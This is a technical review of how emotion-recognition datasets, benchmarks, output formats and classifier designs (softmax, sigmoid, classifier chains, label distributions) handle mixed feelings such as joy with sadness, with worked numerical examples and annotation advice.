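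The 16.28 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what figure careless ticking would produce. Suppose half of all ticks in a dataset were positive, three in ten negative and the rest neither. Two random ticks would include both a positive and a negative 30 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.3), and three random ticks would do so 54 per cent of the time. A fair baseline therefore has to keep the number of ticks in each judgment and the overall frequency of each emotion.

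Öhman and Mohammad generated 10,000 artificial datasets in this way. On average, 39.53 per cent of the multi-label judgments in them were opposed, and none had a rate as low as the real dataset's. Raters combine positive and negative emotions much less often than expected by chance, so the grouping reflects a distinction they recognise.

The baseline can't show which of the remaining opposed judgments were mistakes. But if random ticking explained all of them, about 41 per cent of the multi-label judgments would have to be random (16.28 ÷ 39.53), which seems a lot. A few careless raters don't explain them either, since removing the ten busiest raters lowers the share of opposed judgments among all emotional judgments only from 3.84 to 3.67 per cent.

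Length is a more serious worry, because a long comment can praise one thing and condemn another, as in the earlier example of the new job and the Leeds trains. The share of opposed judgments rises with length, from 1.08 per cent in the shortest fifth of comments to 6.04 per cent in the longest. But even for single-sentence comments, 15.14 per cent of multi-label judgments are opposed. This only partly answers the worry, because Öhman and Mohammad counted sentences by punctuation, which is unreliable on Reddit, and one sentence can have two subjects.

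The count may also be too low, because Demszky and colleagues showed raters the emotions in a table grouped by sentiment. They told raters to ignore the grouping where they saw fit, but the layout may still have discouraged people from ticking emotions in two groups.

The average hides large differences between emotions. When raters ticked joy along with something else, 8.8 per cent of those judgments included a negative emotion. For sadness, 33.0 per cent included a positive one, and for remorse 37.7 per cent. A team building software for condolence messages or complaints should run the count on the emotions its software handles rather than rely on the figure for the whole dataset.

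### Project the labels onto polarity

Öhman and Mohammad tested two methods of polarity projection. The first is a conventional lookup table in which joy, love, optimism and trust are positive, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and pessimism are negative, and anticipation and surprise have no sign. It assigns a tweet the majority sign of its labels, or no polarity if the signs tie. The second method estimates from the training tweets how often each emotion accompanies each polarity, then averages these frequencies over a tweet's labels. It always assigns a polarity.

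They compared both methods with the separate valence judgments, which the organisers had divided into negative, positive and "neutral or mixed". In the table, a "polar" tweet is one that annotators judged clearly positive or clearly negative.

| Tweets | Lookup: answered | Lookup: wrong when it answered | Learned method: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,076 | 92.1% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| 1,681 polar tweets | 94.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
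| 246 tweets with opposed labels | 48.8% | 55.0% | 58.9% |

The lookup's error rate of 3.5 per cent on the polar tweets is low enough for many purposes, and one label, or one sign, is often sufficient. For example, a company that only wants to know whether a large batch of reviews leans positive or negative probably needs nothing better.

However, that figure excludes every tweet that annotators placed in the middle. The lookup has no middle answer, so any answer it gave on those tweets was wrong, and these errors make up about six in seven of its errors across the full set. A deployed system couldn't exclude these tweets because it can't identify them in advance. The test also started from human labels, and a system that had to predict the emotions first would add its own mistakes.

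The learned method's errors are concentrated in the tweets with opposed labels. Annotators placed 38.2 per cent of those tweets in the neutral-or-mixed class, compared with 16.4 per cent of the others. The remaining 152 opposed tweets had a clear polarity and made up 9.0 per cent of all polar tweets. The method predicted the wrong polarity for 33.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.7 per cent of the other polar tweets. They accounted for 51 of its 93 wrong-polarity predictions, or 54.8 per cent.

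Learning a separate polarity for each exact combination of labels hardly helped. "I'm furious about the train, but thrilled we made it home" might be labeled anger and joy, and so might a tweet that is bitter overall. A program given only the labels can't tell the two apart, although one also given the text might. Öhman and Mohammad recommend that systems give no answer, or keep a mixed class, when labels conflict, and that developers report how often a system answers as well as how often it is right.

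A mixed class isn't much use unless it is separate from neutral. The contest's middle class holds both, so an auditor can't tell which of the opposed tweets seemed mixed to annotators and which seemed neutral. Most tweets with hashtags such as #sarcasm also fell into this class. Mohammad and Kiritchenko suggest that sarcastic writers often have mixed emotions, being unhappy about an event while joking about it.

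Projection can also make a system look better than it is. Demszky and colleagues' BERT model scored an average F1 of 0.46 on the full list of emotions plus neutral, 0.64 on a version of Ekman's six emotions plus neutral, and 0.69 on four sentiment groups. Coarser categories are easier partly because some mistakes no longer count. Predicting anger for an annoyed comment, for example, is an error only on the full list. The six-emotion version also turns every positive emotion into joy, so it loses relief and gratitude, which are among the feelings most likely to occur alongside distress.

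### Filter the labels and count again

Most people who use GoEmotions never see the raw judgments. Demszky and colleagues trained their model on labels that at least two raters had chosen, and others have done the same. Suppose three raters read the Leeds message. One ticks excitement and sadness, one ticks excitement, and one ticks excitement and pride. The filter keeps excitement and drops sadness and pride. Dropping labels with a single vote removes some careless ticks, but it also removes the feeling that fewer readers notice, which in a mixed message is often one of the two.

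The filter can also create an opposed set. If the second rater had ticked only excitement and the third only sadness, both labels would survive, even though only the first rater chose both. The 2.68 per cent is therefore not simply what remains of the 5,860 opposed judgments.

The filter removed every label from about 3,700 comments. Demszky and colleagues thought these probably included difficult and emotionally ambiguous texts, and released the unfiltered data partly for that reason.

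Some researchers then filter a second time. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) keeps only the training comments with exactly one label, 36,308 of the 43,410. This is reasonable because comments with one label make a cleaner test of how language models encode emotion. But it removes every comment with opposed labels, so the results can't show how models encode mixed comments.

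Image datasets can lose even more. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FI, a collection of photographs from Flickr and Instagram, kept only 25.9 per cent of its candidate images after a majority vote. Some of the rejected images may have been dull or confusing, but an auditor with only the published set can't tell how many of them drew two different readings.

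### Which benchmarks still accept one answer

The same audit applies to benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare models. If a benchmark accepts only one emotion per item, a high score on it is no evidence that a model can represent mixed feelings.

*EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 400 handwritten questions. The paper criticises earlier work for giving each text a single emotion, and one of its categories, "Mixture of Emotions", covers people who are, for example, sad yet relieved. The prompt tells the model to give "only one single correct answer", but that answer can name a pair of emotions. In one example, two close friends compete for an award, the narrator loses, and one of the six options is "Disappointment & Admiration". The model can therefore choose opposed emotions, but it only has to recognise a combination that someone else has written down.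 Researchers still use the benchmark, and *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) builds its training method around it.

Benchmarks for face, voice and video more often inherit their limits from older data. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) introduces MMEVerse, which combines twelve existing datasets, including the sitcom dialogues of MELD and the film clips of DFEW. Both sort each clip into one of seven categories. FERBench (2025) also reuses older data, taking its 11,072 face images from collections such as RAF-DB and AffectNet. EmoBench-M, a separate benchmark from EmoBench by Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), relies largely on multiple-choice questions and also draws on MELD. A benchmark published in 2026 can thus depend on a labelling decision from 2019, and its builders can't restore a second emotion that the original annotators had no way to record.

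Some benchmarks accept more than one emotion per example. *MER-R1* (2026) describes multi-label recognition as one of the eight tasks in MME-Emotion (2026). Wu and colleagues list 46 benchmarks and the form of answer each accepts. Two of them, VoxEmo (35 speech collections) and MultiEmo-Bench (10,344 images), accept a label distribution, meaning weights over the emotions that add up to one. Many of the others are listed as accepting "labels", which can mean one emotion or several, so a developer has to read the scoring rules before treating a result as evidence about mixed feelings.

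## Choosing an output format and a model to match

A team building its own system doesn't have to keep the output format of its training data if it can relabel some of that data. Every format gives some different emotional states the same output, and no later step can separate them. The model matters too, because some common designs can't give two emotions high scores at the same time.

### Eight formats and a worked example

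If we could measure feelings on a scale from 0 to 1, the Leeds writer on the platform with two suitcases might score 0.9 for joy and 0.8 for sadness. Someone finishing a novel they quite liked might score 0.18 for joy and 0.16 for sadness.

| Format | Leeds writer | Novel reader |
|---|---|---|
| One label plus "mixed" | mixed | mixed |
| Label set | joy, sadness | joy, sadness |
| Label distribution | joy 0.53, sadness 0.47 | joy 0.53, sadness 0.47 |
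| Valence, from a valence-arousal point | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Separate positive and negative scales | positive 0.9, negative 0.8 | positive 0.18, negative 0.16 |
| Independent intensities | joy 0.9, sadness 0.8 | joy 0.18, sadness 0.16 |

Only the last two rows clearly separate the strong feelings from the faint ones.

A single label with "mixed" as an option, the format Amazon Comprehend uses, also leaves the feelings unnamed. A set of labels names them but leaves out their strength and balance. Someone who is overjoyed and a little sad gets the same set as someone in mourning who has had one piece of good news. Whether faint feelings are included depends on the threshold the developer sets. At a threshold of 0.5, the novel reader gets an empty set, just like a person who feels nothing.

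A label distribution records which emotions are present and their relative strengths, but not their overall intensity. The Leeds writer's joy of 0.9 and sadness of 0.8 become 0.53 and 0.47, and so do the novel reader's 0.18 and 0.16. Adding a "neutral" category helps a little, because the novel reader's scores can then stay at 0.18 and 0.16, with neutral at 0.66. But the Leeds writer's scores add up to 1.7 and must still be scaled down to total 1, which gives the same result as joy at 0.6 and sadness at 0.53.

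A valence-arousal point puts both people close to neutral on valence. Arousal may separate them, since strong feelings often involve more agitation, but a person with high arousal and middling valence might just be startled. *EM2LDL* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists "cannot capture opposing values" as a limitation of this format, although the same table marks it as able to handle mixed emotions.

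Separate positive and negative scales keep both strengths, which is all that MIN and Griffin's index need. Like "mixed", they don't name the feelings.

Independent intensities record which emotions are present and how strong each one is, but not what each feeling is about. Someone who is thrilled about a job offer and sad about leaving Mum gets the same output as someone who is both thrilled and sad about the job itself, although an employer would expect only the second person to turn it down.

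Labels tied to a target or a stretch of text fill that gap. For the Leeds message, the output would be joy about getting the job and sadness about leaving Mum. *M3HG* (2025), a model for conversations, predicts triplets made up of an utterance, its emotion and the utterance that caused it. Its evaluation scores whole triplets, so the right emotion with the wrong cause doesn't count. Targets alone don't record strength or distinguish a mixed feeling from a case like the earlier text about the great job and the disgraceful trains.

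A free description, such as "thrilled about the job, still tearful about leaving Mum", can record all of these differences. But a program can't count or compare descriptions until another step converts them to a fixed format. For example, *Lotus at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) trained one language model to write an explanation of each sentence, then gave the sentence and the explanation to a smaller model, which predicted a set of labels from five emotions.

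Developers can calculate most of the simpler formats from intensities. The intensities of the strongest positive and strongest negative emotions give the two scales, and the difference between them gives a net valence. Dividing each intensity by the total gives a distribution, and applying a cut-off to the intensities gives a label set. None of these steps can be reversed, so intensities are worth collecting when the budget allows.

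### Why a softmax can't score two emotions above 0.5

Most classifiers first calculate one raw score per emotion, which can be any positive or negative number. A final step turns each raw score z into an output p between 0 and 1, usually with one of two functions:

softmax: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

sigmoid: pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Suppose a model that uses Ekman's six emotions gives the Leeds message a raw score of 2.2 for happiness, 1.39 for sadness and −3 for each of the other four. The second row of the table shows what happens if every raw score is 3 lower.

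| Raw scores | Sigmoid outputs | Softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness 2.2, sadness 1.39, others −3 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.30 |
| Happiness −0.8, sadness −1.61, others −6 | 0.31 and 0.17 | 0.68 and 0.30 |

Softmax outputs add up to one, so two can't both be above 0.5. Each sigmoid output depends only on its own emotion's raw score, so any number of them can pass 0.5. The second row also shows why a softmax loses overall strength. Lowering every raw score by the same amount multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out.

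Replacing a softmax with sigmoids isn't enough to represent mixed feelings if each training label names only one emotion. In both designs, the usual training method moves each raw score in proportion to the gap between its output and its target. If the label for the Leeds message is happiness alone, the target for sadness is 0, and both designs learn to lower the score for sadness. If the label contains both emotions, the two sigmoid outputs can both move towards 1, while the closest softmax outputs are 0.5 each.

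The usual loss for sigmoids is binary cross-entropy, which *MERP* (2026), a recent multi-label emotion model, also uses. If y is 1 when annotators chose the emotion and 0 when they didn't, the loss for one emotion is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and the total is the average over all emotions and examples. A high output for happiness therefore doesn't add to the loss for sadness.

The sigmoid output of a model trained on yes/no labels estimates the probability that annotators would tick an emotion, not how strong the emotion is. "I'm a tiny bit sad to be going" might score 0.95 for sadness because the writer states it outright, even though the sadness is slight.

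### One yes/no output per emotion

The simplest multi-label method, binary relevance, treats each emotion as its own yes/no question. A developer can train a separate model for each emotion or one shared model with a sigmoid output for each.

Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) compared the two designs in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, using 1,090 sentences from app reviews labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions plus neutral. They trained nine models in both designs, all of the older kind of language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Separate models did better for eight of the nine language models. The best set of separate models had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each emotion) of 0.450, compared with 0.387 for the best shared model. The separate models took about nine times as long per sentence, but the best set still took only 3.45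 milliseconds.

Scores varied a good deal between test folds, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. But Motger and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint of the shared model scored best on the test fold, while always using the last checkpoint of the separate models. This favours the shared model, so the real advantage of separate models may be larger. The comparison provides little evidence about mixed feelings because 85.8 per cent of the sentences had only one label.

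Much of the gap comes from rare emotions. The best shared model never predicted anger, fear or surprise, which appeared in 27, 24 and 54 sentences. It labelled "I hate telegram" as sadness. The best set of separate models found some examples of all three, but its F1 scores for them were only 0.10 to 0.21.

A common remedy is to multiply the loss on a rare emotion's positive examples by the ratio of negative to positive examples. For anger the weight would be about 39 (1,063 ÷ 27). This changes what the output means. If the true probability of anger is p and the weight is w, the loss is lowest when the output is

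wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With this weight, the output passes 0.5 whenever p exceeds anger's share of the data, here 2.5 per cent. The weighted model therefore flags a sentence when anger is more likely than usual, and an output of 0.5 no longer means an even chance. In principle, a developer could get the same result by keeping the ordinary loss and lowering the threshold for anger to 2.5 per cent.

Motger and colleagues combined this weighting with 2,218 reviews written by a language model, which raised the best shared model's macro F1 by 0.204, to about 0.59. They labelled each artificial review with the one emotion they had requested, so the reviews help with rare emotions but add no examples of two emotions together. A team that needs joy with sadness would have to request reviews that express both. Prompting a large commercial model with examples scored higher, at 0.642, but took about 350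 times as long per sentence as the best set of separate models.

Long emotion lists create another imbalance, because most emotions are absent from most texts. Asymmetric loss multiplies the loss on an absent emotion by a power of the model's output, often the fourth. An output of 0.1 for an absent emotion then has almost no effect on training (0.1⁴ is 0.0001), while a mistaken output of 0.9 keeps about two-thirds of its weight. Focal loss also reduces the weight of easy examples, but does so for both present and absent emotions. *University of Indonesia at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Hanif, Yulianrifat and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two losses. It reported a larger gain from freezing a large text-encoding model and training a small classifier on its output. This approach averaged a macro F1 of 47.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for models trained in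 full.

Developers need separate data for choosing thresholds, because choosing each emotion's threshold on the test set makes the score too high. For this reason, *Coarse composition suffices* (2026), a study of multi-label prediction for antimicrobial peptides, also reports an "honest" F1, with thresholds chosen on held-out parts of the training data and fixed before testing. This precaution matters most for rare emotions, since a threshold based on two dozen examples can easily fit chance features of those examples.

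### Asking a language model once or several times

Language models that generate text can list every emotion in one response or answer yes or no for each emotion in turn. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *JNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, training Qwen 32B on the same data for each. Yes/no questions scored higher in all four languages where they made this comparison, with macro F1 gains of 0.053 in Afrikaans, 0.032 in Romanian, 0.014 in English and 0.009 in Nigerian Pidgin.

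When Xue and colleagues compared the two methods on individual sentences, yes/no questions mostly helped in English and Swedish, while listing did better in Chinese and Kinyarwanda. They attribute this to the number of emotions per sentence, and suggest using yes/no questions for texts that express several. The label counts in *BRIGHTER* (2025), the dataset they used, don't fit this explanation well. In the test set, 24.3 per cent of Chinese sentences have more than one emotion, compared with 18.8 per cent of Swedish ones. A team working in one language should test both methods rather than choose by the number of emotions per sentence.

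Yes/no questions also take more computation, because a list of 27 emotions requires 27 questions per message. Each answer is independent of the others, as with separate models.

### Telling "both" from "one or the other"

Independent outputs have a weakness that matters especially for mixed feelings. For example, the earlier message "Well, that's me off to Leeds, then" could be cheerful or miserable. Suppose the true probabilities are as follows.

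| | Sadness present | Sadness absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Joy present** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Joy absent** | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Joy has a total probability of 0.60 (0.18 with sadness and 0.42 without), and sadness has 0.54 (0.18 with joy and 0.36 without). A perfectly accurate pair of sigmoids would output these totals, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would report joy and sadness together, even though the probability that both are present is only 0.18. A system with independent outputs can therefore report a mixed feeling when it is only uncertain which emotion is present. It needs to predict the combination to avoid this.

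One solution is to make each combination of emotions its own class. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers hate speech, describes converting a multi-label task into a single multi-class task like this as one of the two most common approaches, alongside binary relevance. A softmax works well here because the combinations are mutually exclusive. It would give "joy alone" a probability of 0.42 for the ambiguous message, and could give "joy and sadness" 0.9 for the Leeds message.

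Treating each combination of emotions as its own class is difficult because the number of classes grows so quickly. Six emotions have 64 possible combinations, counting the empty one, and 27 emotions have more than 134 million. In practice, a developer keeps only the combinations in the training data, so the model can never predict a new one. The examples are also thinly spread across combinations. The filtered GoEmotions labels include about 1,025 comments with opposed labels. Its 12 positive and 11 negative emotions form 132 possible opposed pairs, so an even spread would leave about eight comments per pair. This method suits a short emotion list, or a team that cares about a few specific combinations and can collect examples of them.

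Classifier chains need less data. The first model predicts whether the text expresses joy, the next uses the text and that prediction to predict sadness, and so on through the list of emotions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) presents chains as the remedy for binary relevance, which takes little compute but ignores the relationships between labels.

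The order in which a chain predicts the emotions can change the result. On the ambiguous message, a chain that starts with joy gives it a probability of 0.60 and outputs "yes". Given joy, the probability of sadness is 0.18 ÷ 0.60, or 0.30, so the chain returns joy alone. A chain that starts with sadness gives it a probability of 0.54 and outputs "yes". Given sadness, the probability of joy is 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or 0.33, so the chain returns sadness alone. Both answers avoid the false mixture, but they contradict each other. The usual fix is to run several chains in different orders and average their outputs. *Coarse composition suffices* describes averaging eight chains, and notes that this spreads the problem of committing to an early answer over the different orders without removing it.

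Order may matter less when a language model assigns the labels. *MoVa* (2025), a study that classifies texts by moral values rather than emotions, found average differences within 0.02 on Reddit comments when it changed the order. Chains also did better than separate questions for all five values, raising F1 for "care" from 0.35 to between 0.57 and 0.59. Xue and colleagues found that separate questions did better, but they compared them with a single list and trained their model for the task, so the two results don't conflict. Few published studies directly compare chains, combination classes and separate outputs on emotion data, and the choice between them still depends mostly on a team's own tests.

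### Learning a label distribution

Distribution learning trains a softmax to match a set of weights instead of a single right answer. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted weights p are from the target weights y:

KL = Σ yᵢ log(yᵢ / pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the target. For a target of joy 0.53 and sadness 0.47, it is about 0.002 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 0.45 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss therefore penalises a model that predicts mostly one emotion when both are present, which makes it attractive for mixed feelings.

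The targets take a lot of labor to collect. EM2LDL contains 3,998 short recordings that switch between English, Mandarin and Cantonese. Twenty people listened to every recording and ticked any of 32 emotions, which adds up to almost 80,000 judgments for about four hours of speech. Li, Shi and colleagues then divided each emotion's ticks by the recording's total ticks and treated the result as the emotion's relative intensity.

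Dividing each emotion's votes by the total number of votes discards information. Joy and sadness each get 0.5 if all 20 listeners tick both, if three tick both and the other 17 tick nothing, or if half tick only joy and half only sadness. The share of listeners who notice an emotion is also an imperfect guide to its strength, because a slight irritation may be obvious to everyone.

Converting ratings into a distribution can discard intensities that a dataset recorded. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-guided Prototypical Co-occurrence Learning for Mixed Emotion Recognition*, trained a model on DMER, a dataset of brain signals, other bodily signals and facial video. Its 80 participants watched 32 video clips and rated five positive and five negative feelings after each, from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). The ratings were then normalised into a distribution. If this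 means dividing each rating by the total, a viewer who gave every feeling a 1 and a viewer who gave every feeling a 5 both get 0.1 for each feeling.

The strongest evidence on how to train with such targets comes from *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, which tested three methods on four collections of English speech. One method trained the model on only the most popular label (a hard label), and the other two trained it on the shares of annotators' votes, using either cross-entropy or KL divergence as the loss. On test sets that kept every recording, vote shares with cross-entropy beat hard labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. On CREMA-D, when the training set also kept every recording, macro F1 was 0.710 with vote shares and 0.607 with hard labels.

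Training with KL divergence did worst, with an F1 of 0.414 in the same comparison. This is strange because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the target, so the two losses should update a model in exactly the same way. Something else in the training must have differed, perhaps how the software calculated or averaged the loss. The comparison supports using vote shares but is weak evidence against KL divergence.

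The same study gives a simple way to get label sets from a softmax, which is to count any emotion that scores above 1/C as present, where C is the number of emotions. With six emotions the threshold is about 0.17, so the single-label system from the first section, which gave the Leeds message 0.52 for happiness and 0.41 for sadness, would return both. A team that can't retrain its model could try this straight away. But with 28 categories the threshold falls to 0.036, so emotions with very low scores count as present, and the method still can't distinguish mixed feelings from uncertainty.

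It is hard to say whether distributions work better than label sets, because published comparisons often change the model as well. Li, Liu and colleagues added a softmax to CARAT, a multi-label model, so that it would output a distribution, and compared it with their own system. Their system did much better but, unlike CARAT, it was designed to output distributions.

### Losses that favour common combinations

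Some methods add a term to the loss that reflects which emotions usually go together. The speech study counted how often each pair appeared in the training labels and penalised the model for predicting rare pairs. Scores improved on the study's largest collection, even on tests that accepted only one emotion. *HeLo* (2025) instead measures how similar the labels' patterns are in the training data and trains the model to reproduce those similarities as well as the distribution.

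Correlation losses make sense when data are scarce, since knowing that anger often comes with disgust helps a model find disgust. They are risky for mixed feelings because they discourage rare pairs, including opposed ones. Li, Liu and colleagues even build in the assumption that emotions of opposite valence tend to exclude each other. A model can then improve on average while getting worse at recognizing joy with sadness. To check for this, it helps to train a version without the correlation loss and compare the two on opposed sets alone.

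### Predicting strength

Intensity models need annotators to rate how strong each emotion is, and such data are scarcer. The contest that Xue and colleagues entered had labels for which emotions were present in 28 languages but intensity labels in only 11. Their model's output was phrases such as "moderate degree of anger, low degree of sadness", and the contest scored its predictions by their correlation with annotators' ratings.

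Asking about one emotion at a time helped here too, on average. With the same model and training data, Xue and colleagues got an average correlation over eight languages of 0.736 when they asked about each emotion separately and 0.706 when the model listed all the emotions at once. In English, listing them all at once did better, with 0.802 against 0.787. The system did worst where there were few examples, as with strong surprise and strong joy. This is a problem for mixed feelings like the Leeds writer's, which include strong joy.

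*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) found that changing which number stood for which rating could change a prompted language model's answer. In one example, the model kept answering 5 after the scale was reversed, so its rating changed from "very positive" to "very negative". Using words instead of numbers made models much more sensitive to the order of the labels but barely changed accuracy. Among the factors tested, only using fewer points on the scale consistently improved both accuracy and stability. A scale of none, low, moderate and high is therefore a safer start than one from 0 to 10, and running a sample with the scale reversed is a useful check.

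One model can also produce several formats. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) describes an image model with 26 independent emotion outputs and three numbers for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). Training adds together the losses for the two formats. Other models use one output for which emotions are present and another for their relative strength.

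### What the system does with the output

The best output format often depends on what the product does with the output. Suppose a company passes a message to a senior member of staff when anger is above 0.6, and a customer writes: "Three weeks without a refund is a disgrace, but Priya on your phone line was wonderful." If anger and gratitude are both 0.9, a distribution gives each a share of 0.5, so the rule misses the customer. Without the praise for Priya, anger would have had a share of 1 and the message would have been passed on. With independent intensities, anger stays at 0.9 in both cases. Any rule that depends on one feeling regardless of the others needs independent outputs or separate positive and negative scales.

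A chatbot that writes replies needs the names of the feelings and preferably their targets, so that it doesn't congratulate someone on leaving Mum. It often doesn't need to know exactly how strong each feeling is. Free description may be enough if the same language model reads the message and writes the reply, but it is harder for developers to check.

Averages can mislead in reports on thousands of messages. Averaging distributions gives a mild complaint as much weight as a furious one. Averaging intensities avoids this, but a thousand people who each feel both happy and sad produce the same averages as five hundred happy people and five hundred sad people if the second group's feelings are twice as strong. The team has to count the mixed messages, for instance those with a MIN above a chosen value, before averaging.

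Most teams will start with a label set and independent sigmoid outputs, because the available data support that choice. They should store the output for every emotion along with the final labels, so they can change a threshold later without rerunning the model on every message.

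## Labelling mixed feelings without mistaking disagreement for them

A model with a separate output for each emotion can return joy and sadness together, but it learns when to do so from reference labels. Those labels can be the same whether annotators disagreed about a message or all saw a mixed feeling in it. Suppose five annotators may each tick as many emotions as they like. If all five tick joy and sadness for one message, while three tick only joy and two tick only sadness for another, both messages could be labelled with joy and sadness.

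An aggregation rule turns these answers into one label set per message. If the rule keeps every emotion that more than half of the annotators ticked, A becomes {joy, sadness} and B becomes {joy}. If it keeps every emotion that at least two annotators ticked, as the GoEmotions filter does, both messages become {joy, sadness}. No annotator reported mixed feelings in B, but a model trained on this label would learn that B expresses them.

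Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, give a similar example with three annotators. In one case, the first annotator ticks fear and anticipation, the second ticks fear, and the third ticks "no emotion". In another, two annotators tick fear and one ticks anticipation. In both cases, two-thirds of the annotators tick fear and one-third tick anticipation, but only the first case has an annotator who ticks both. The shares would also be the same if the third annotator in the first case had skipped the item and the software had counted the blank as "no" for both emotions.

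### Whose feeling the label describes

An annotator can report their own feeling, judge what a writer felt, or say how a text would affect a reader. Earlier sections showed that readers often miss what writers say they felt. Another problem arises when the instructions don't specify which of the three to label. Öhman and colleagues point out that a sentence can name an emotion, imply a character's state or move the reader, and that guidelines rarely specify which one counts.

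If annotators of the Leeds message are asked only "Which emotions does this message contain?", one may tick joy for the writer and another sadness for Mum. The combined label then looks like one person's mixed feelings, but the two emotions belong to different people. Asking "What was the writer feeling when they wrote this?" removes that problem, although readers can still guess wrongly.

Only the writer can say whether they felt a sadness they didn't mention, so collecting some self-reports is worthwhile even if readers label the rest. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes *MuSE*, a collection of recorded speech with both self-reports and outside ratings. Its speakers watched short videos, answered emotional questions and reported their own emotions, and online workers separately rated the recordings.

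### How to put the question

If annotators can choose only one emotion, five people who all see both joy and sadness in a message still have to pick one. Three might choose joy and two sadness, which is the same tally as if three had seen only joy and two only sadness. A single-choice question therefore can't distinguish a mixed feeling that everyone agrees on from a disagreement. When annotators can tick several emotions, a three-to-two split is stronger evidence of disagreement, because each annotator could have ticked both and didn't.

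*SeedBERT* (2022) reports that annotators of video clips agreed well when they selected all the emotions present, but much less when they selected the main one. They seemed to focus on different parts of the sentence when choosing the main emotion. This didn't explain every case, since annotators who chose anger and those who chose disgust justified their choices with the same words.

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest English speech collection, 409 hours of podcast speech in which at least five people rated each clip. Raters first chose the dominant emotion, called the primary emotion. They were then asked to "pick all the emotional classes that you perceived in the audio", including the primary one (wording from Lotfian, 2018). Because the second answer records every emotion a rater perceived, a builder can look for individual raters who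 heard both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion.

Researchers don't always use that second answer. Chou (2023) illustrates "emotion co-occurrence" with an MSP-Podcast clip whose primary emotion five raters labelled as neutral, neutral, sad, angry and disgust. The tally includes only one answer from each rater, so it shows that they disagreed but not whether any of them heard two emotions.

Tick-all questions also have a weakness, because people differ in how many boxes they tick. Öhman and colleagues compared GoEmotions raters with others who had judged the same comments. Per comment, the middle half of raters ticked between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more emotions than their peers, but one rater ticked almost two more. Some people also avoid particular combinations. Two annotators who labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* for the same study used nearly the same number of labels per passage,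 yet one never combined anger with joy and the other did so more often than chance. A dataset's share of mixed items therefore depends partly on who labelled it.

Asking about each emotion in turn reduces this problem, because an annotator has to consider sadness before leaving it out. BRIGHTER's English raters scored each of six emotions from 0 to 3. Such ratings also record strength, but converting them carelessly into present-or-absent labels can undo the benefit. Palotti (2023), in *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion*, notes that earlier work on the video collection CMU-MOSEI, which also uses a 0-to-3 scale, treated any emotion rated above 0 as present, and questions whether that cut-off is justified. If a team applies it to averaged ratings, one annotator's 1 for sadness is enough to get a happy clip labelled as mixed.

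For valence alone, four options are enough: positive, negative, both and neither. These separate mixed from neutral, which the polarity labels in the 2018 tweet contest could not. Öhman and Mohammad used this format and told participants to choose "Both" only if both were really present, not if they were unsure. An "unclear" option would give unsure participants another answer to choose. GoEmotions had one, and raters with at least 100 answers used it between 0 and about 13 per cent of the time.

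### How much context to show

Öhman and Mohammad used the four options to test how much a sentence changes people's judgments of a word. They got usable answers from 29 university students, who saw each of 50 English words alone and later in two different sentences, with at least eight other items in between. Not everybody finished, so the study had 1,617 pairs of judgments of the same word by the same person.

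Participants changed their judgment in 56.8 per cent of pairs when they saw the word in a sentence. "Both" fell from 23.2 per cent of judgments of words alone to 8.9 per cent of judgments in sentences. Of the words that a participant had first marked "Both", only 13.9 per cent kept that label, while 39.2 per cent became positive, 34.9 per cent negative and 12 per cent "Neither".

Participants also placed one to eight points on a wheel of emotions, where the angle gave the emotion and the distance from the centre gave its strength. Öhman and Mohammad calculated intensity, I, as the points' average distance from the centre. They calculated coherence, C, by finding the points' average position and dividing its distance from the centre by I. C is 1 if all the points lie in one direction, and 0 if equally strong points lie in opposite directions and cancel out.

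Joy and sadness are opposite each other on the wheel. With the intensities from the previous section, the Leeds writer's joy would be a point 0.9 from the centre, and the sadness a point 0.8 away on the other side. The average position is 0.05 from the centre, so I = 0.85 and C = 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.06. The novel reader's 0.18 and 0.16 also give a C of about 0.06, but an I of only 0.17. Mixed feelings therefore have low C whether they are strong or faint, but I is high only when they are strong.

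When participants saw the words in sentences, the average intensity of their associations didn't change (the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.023 to 0.026). In answers with several points, the associations pointed more in one direction, raising coherence by 0.069.

However, coherence doesn't directly measure mixed feelings. Fear and anger are also opposite each other on Plutchik's wheel, so someone who is equally afraid and angry gets a C of 0, although both feelings are unpleasant. Anyone who reuses the instrument should check which emotions the points represent before counting a low C as mixed feelings.

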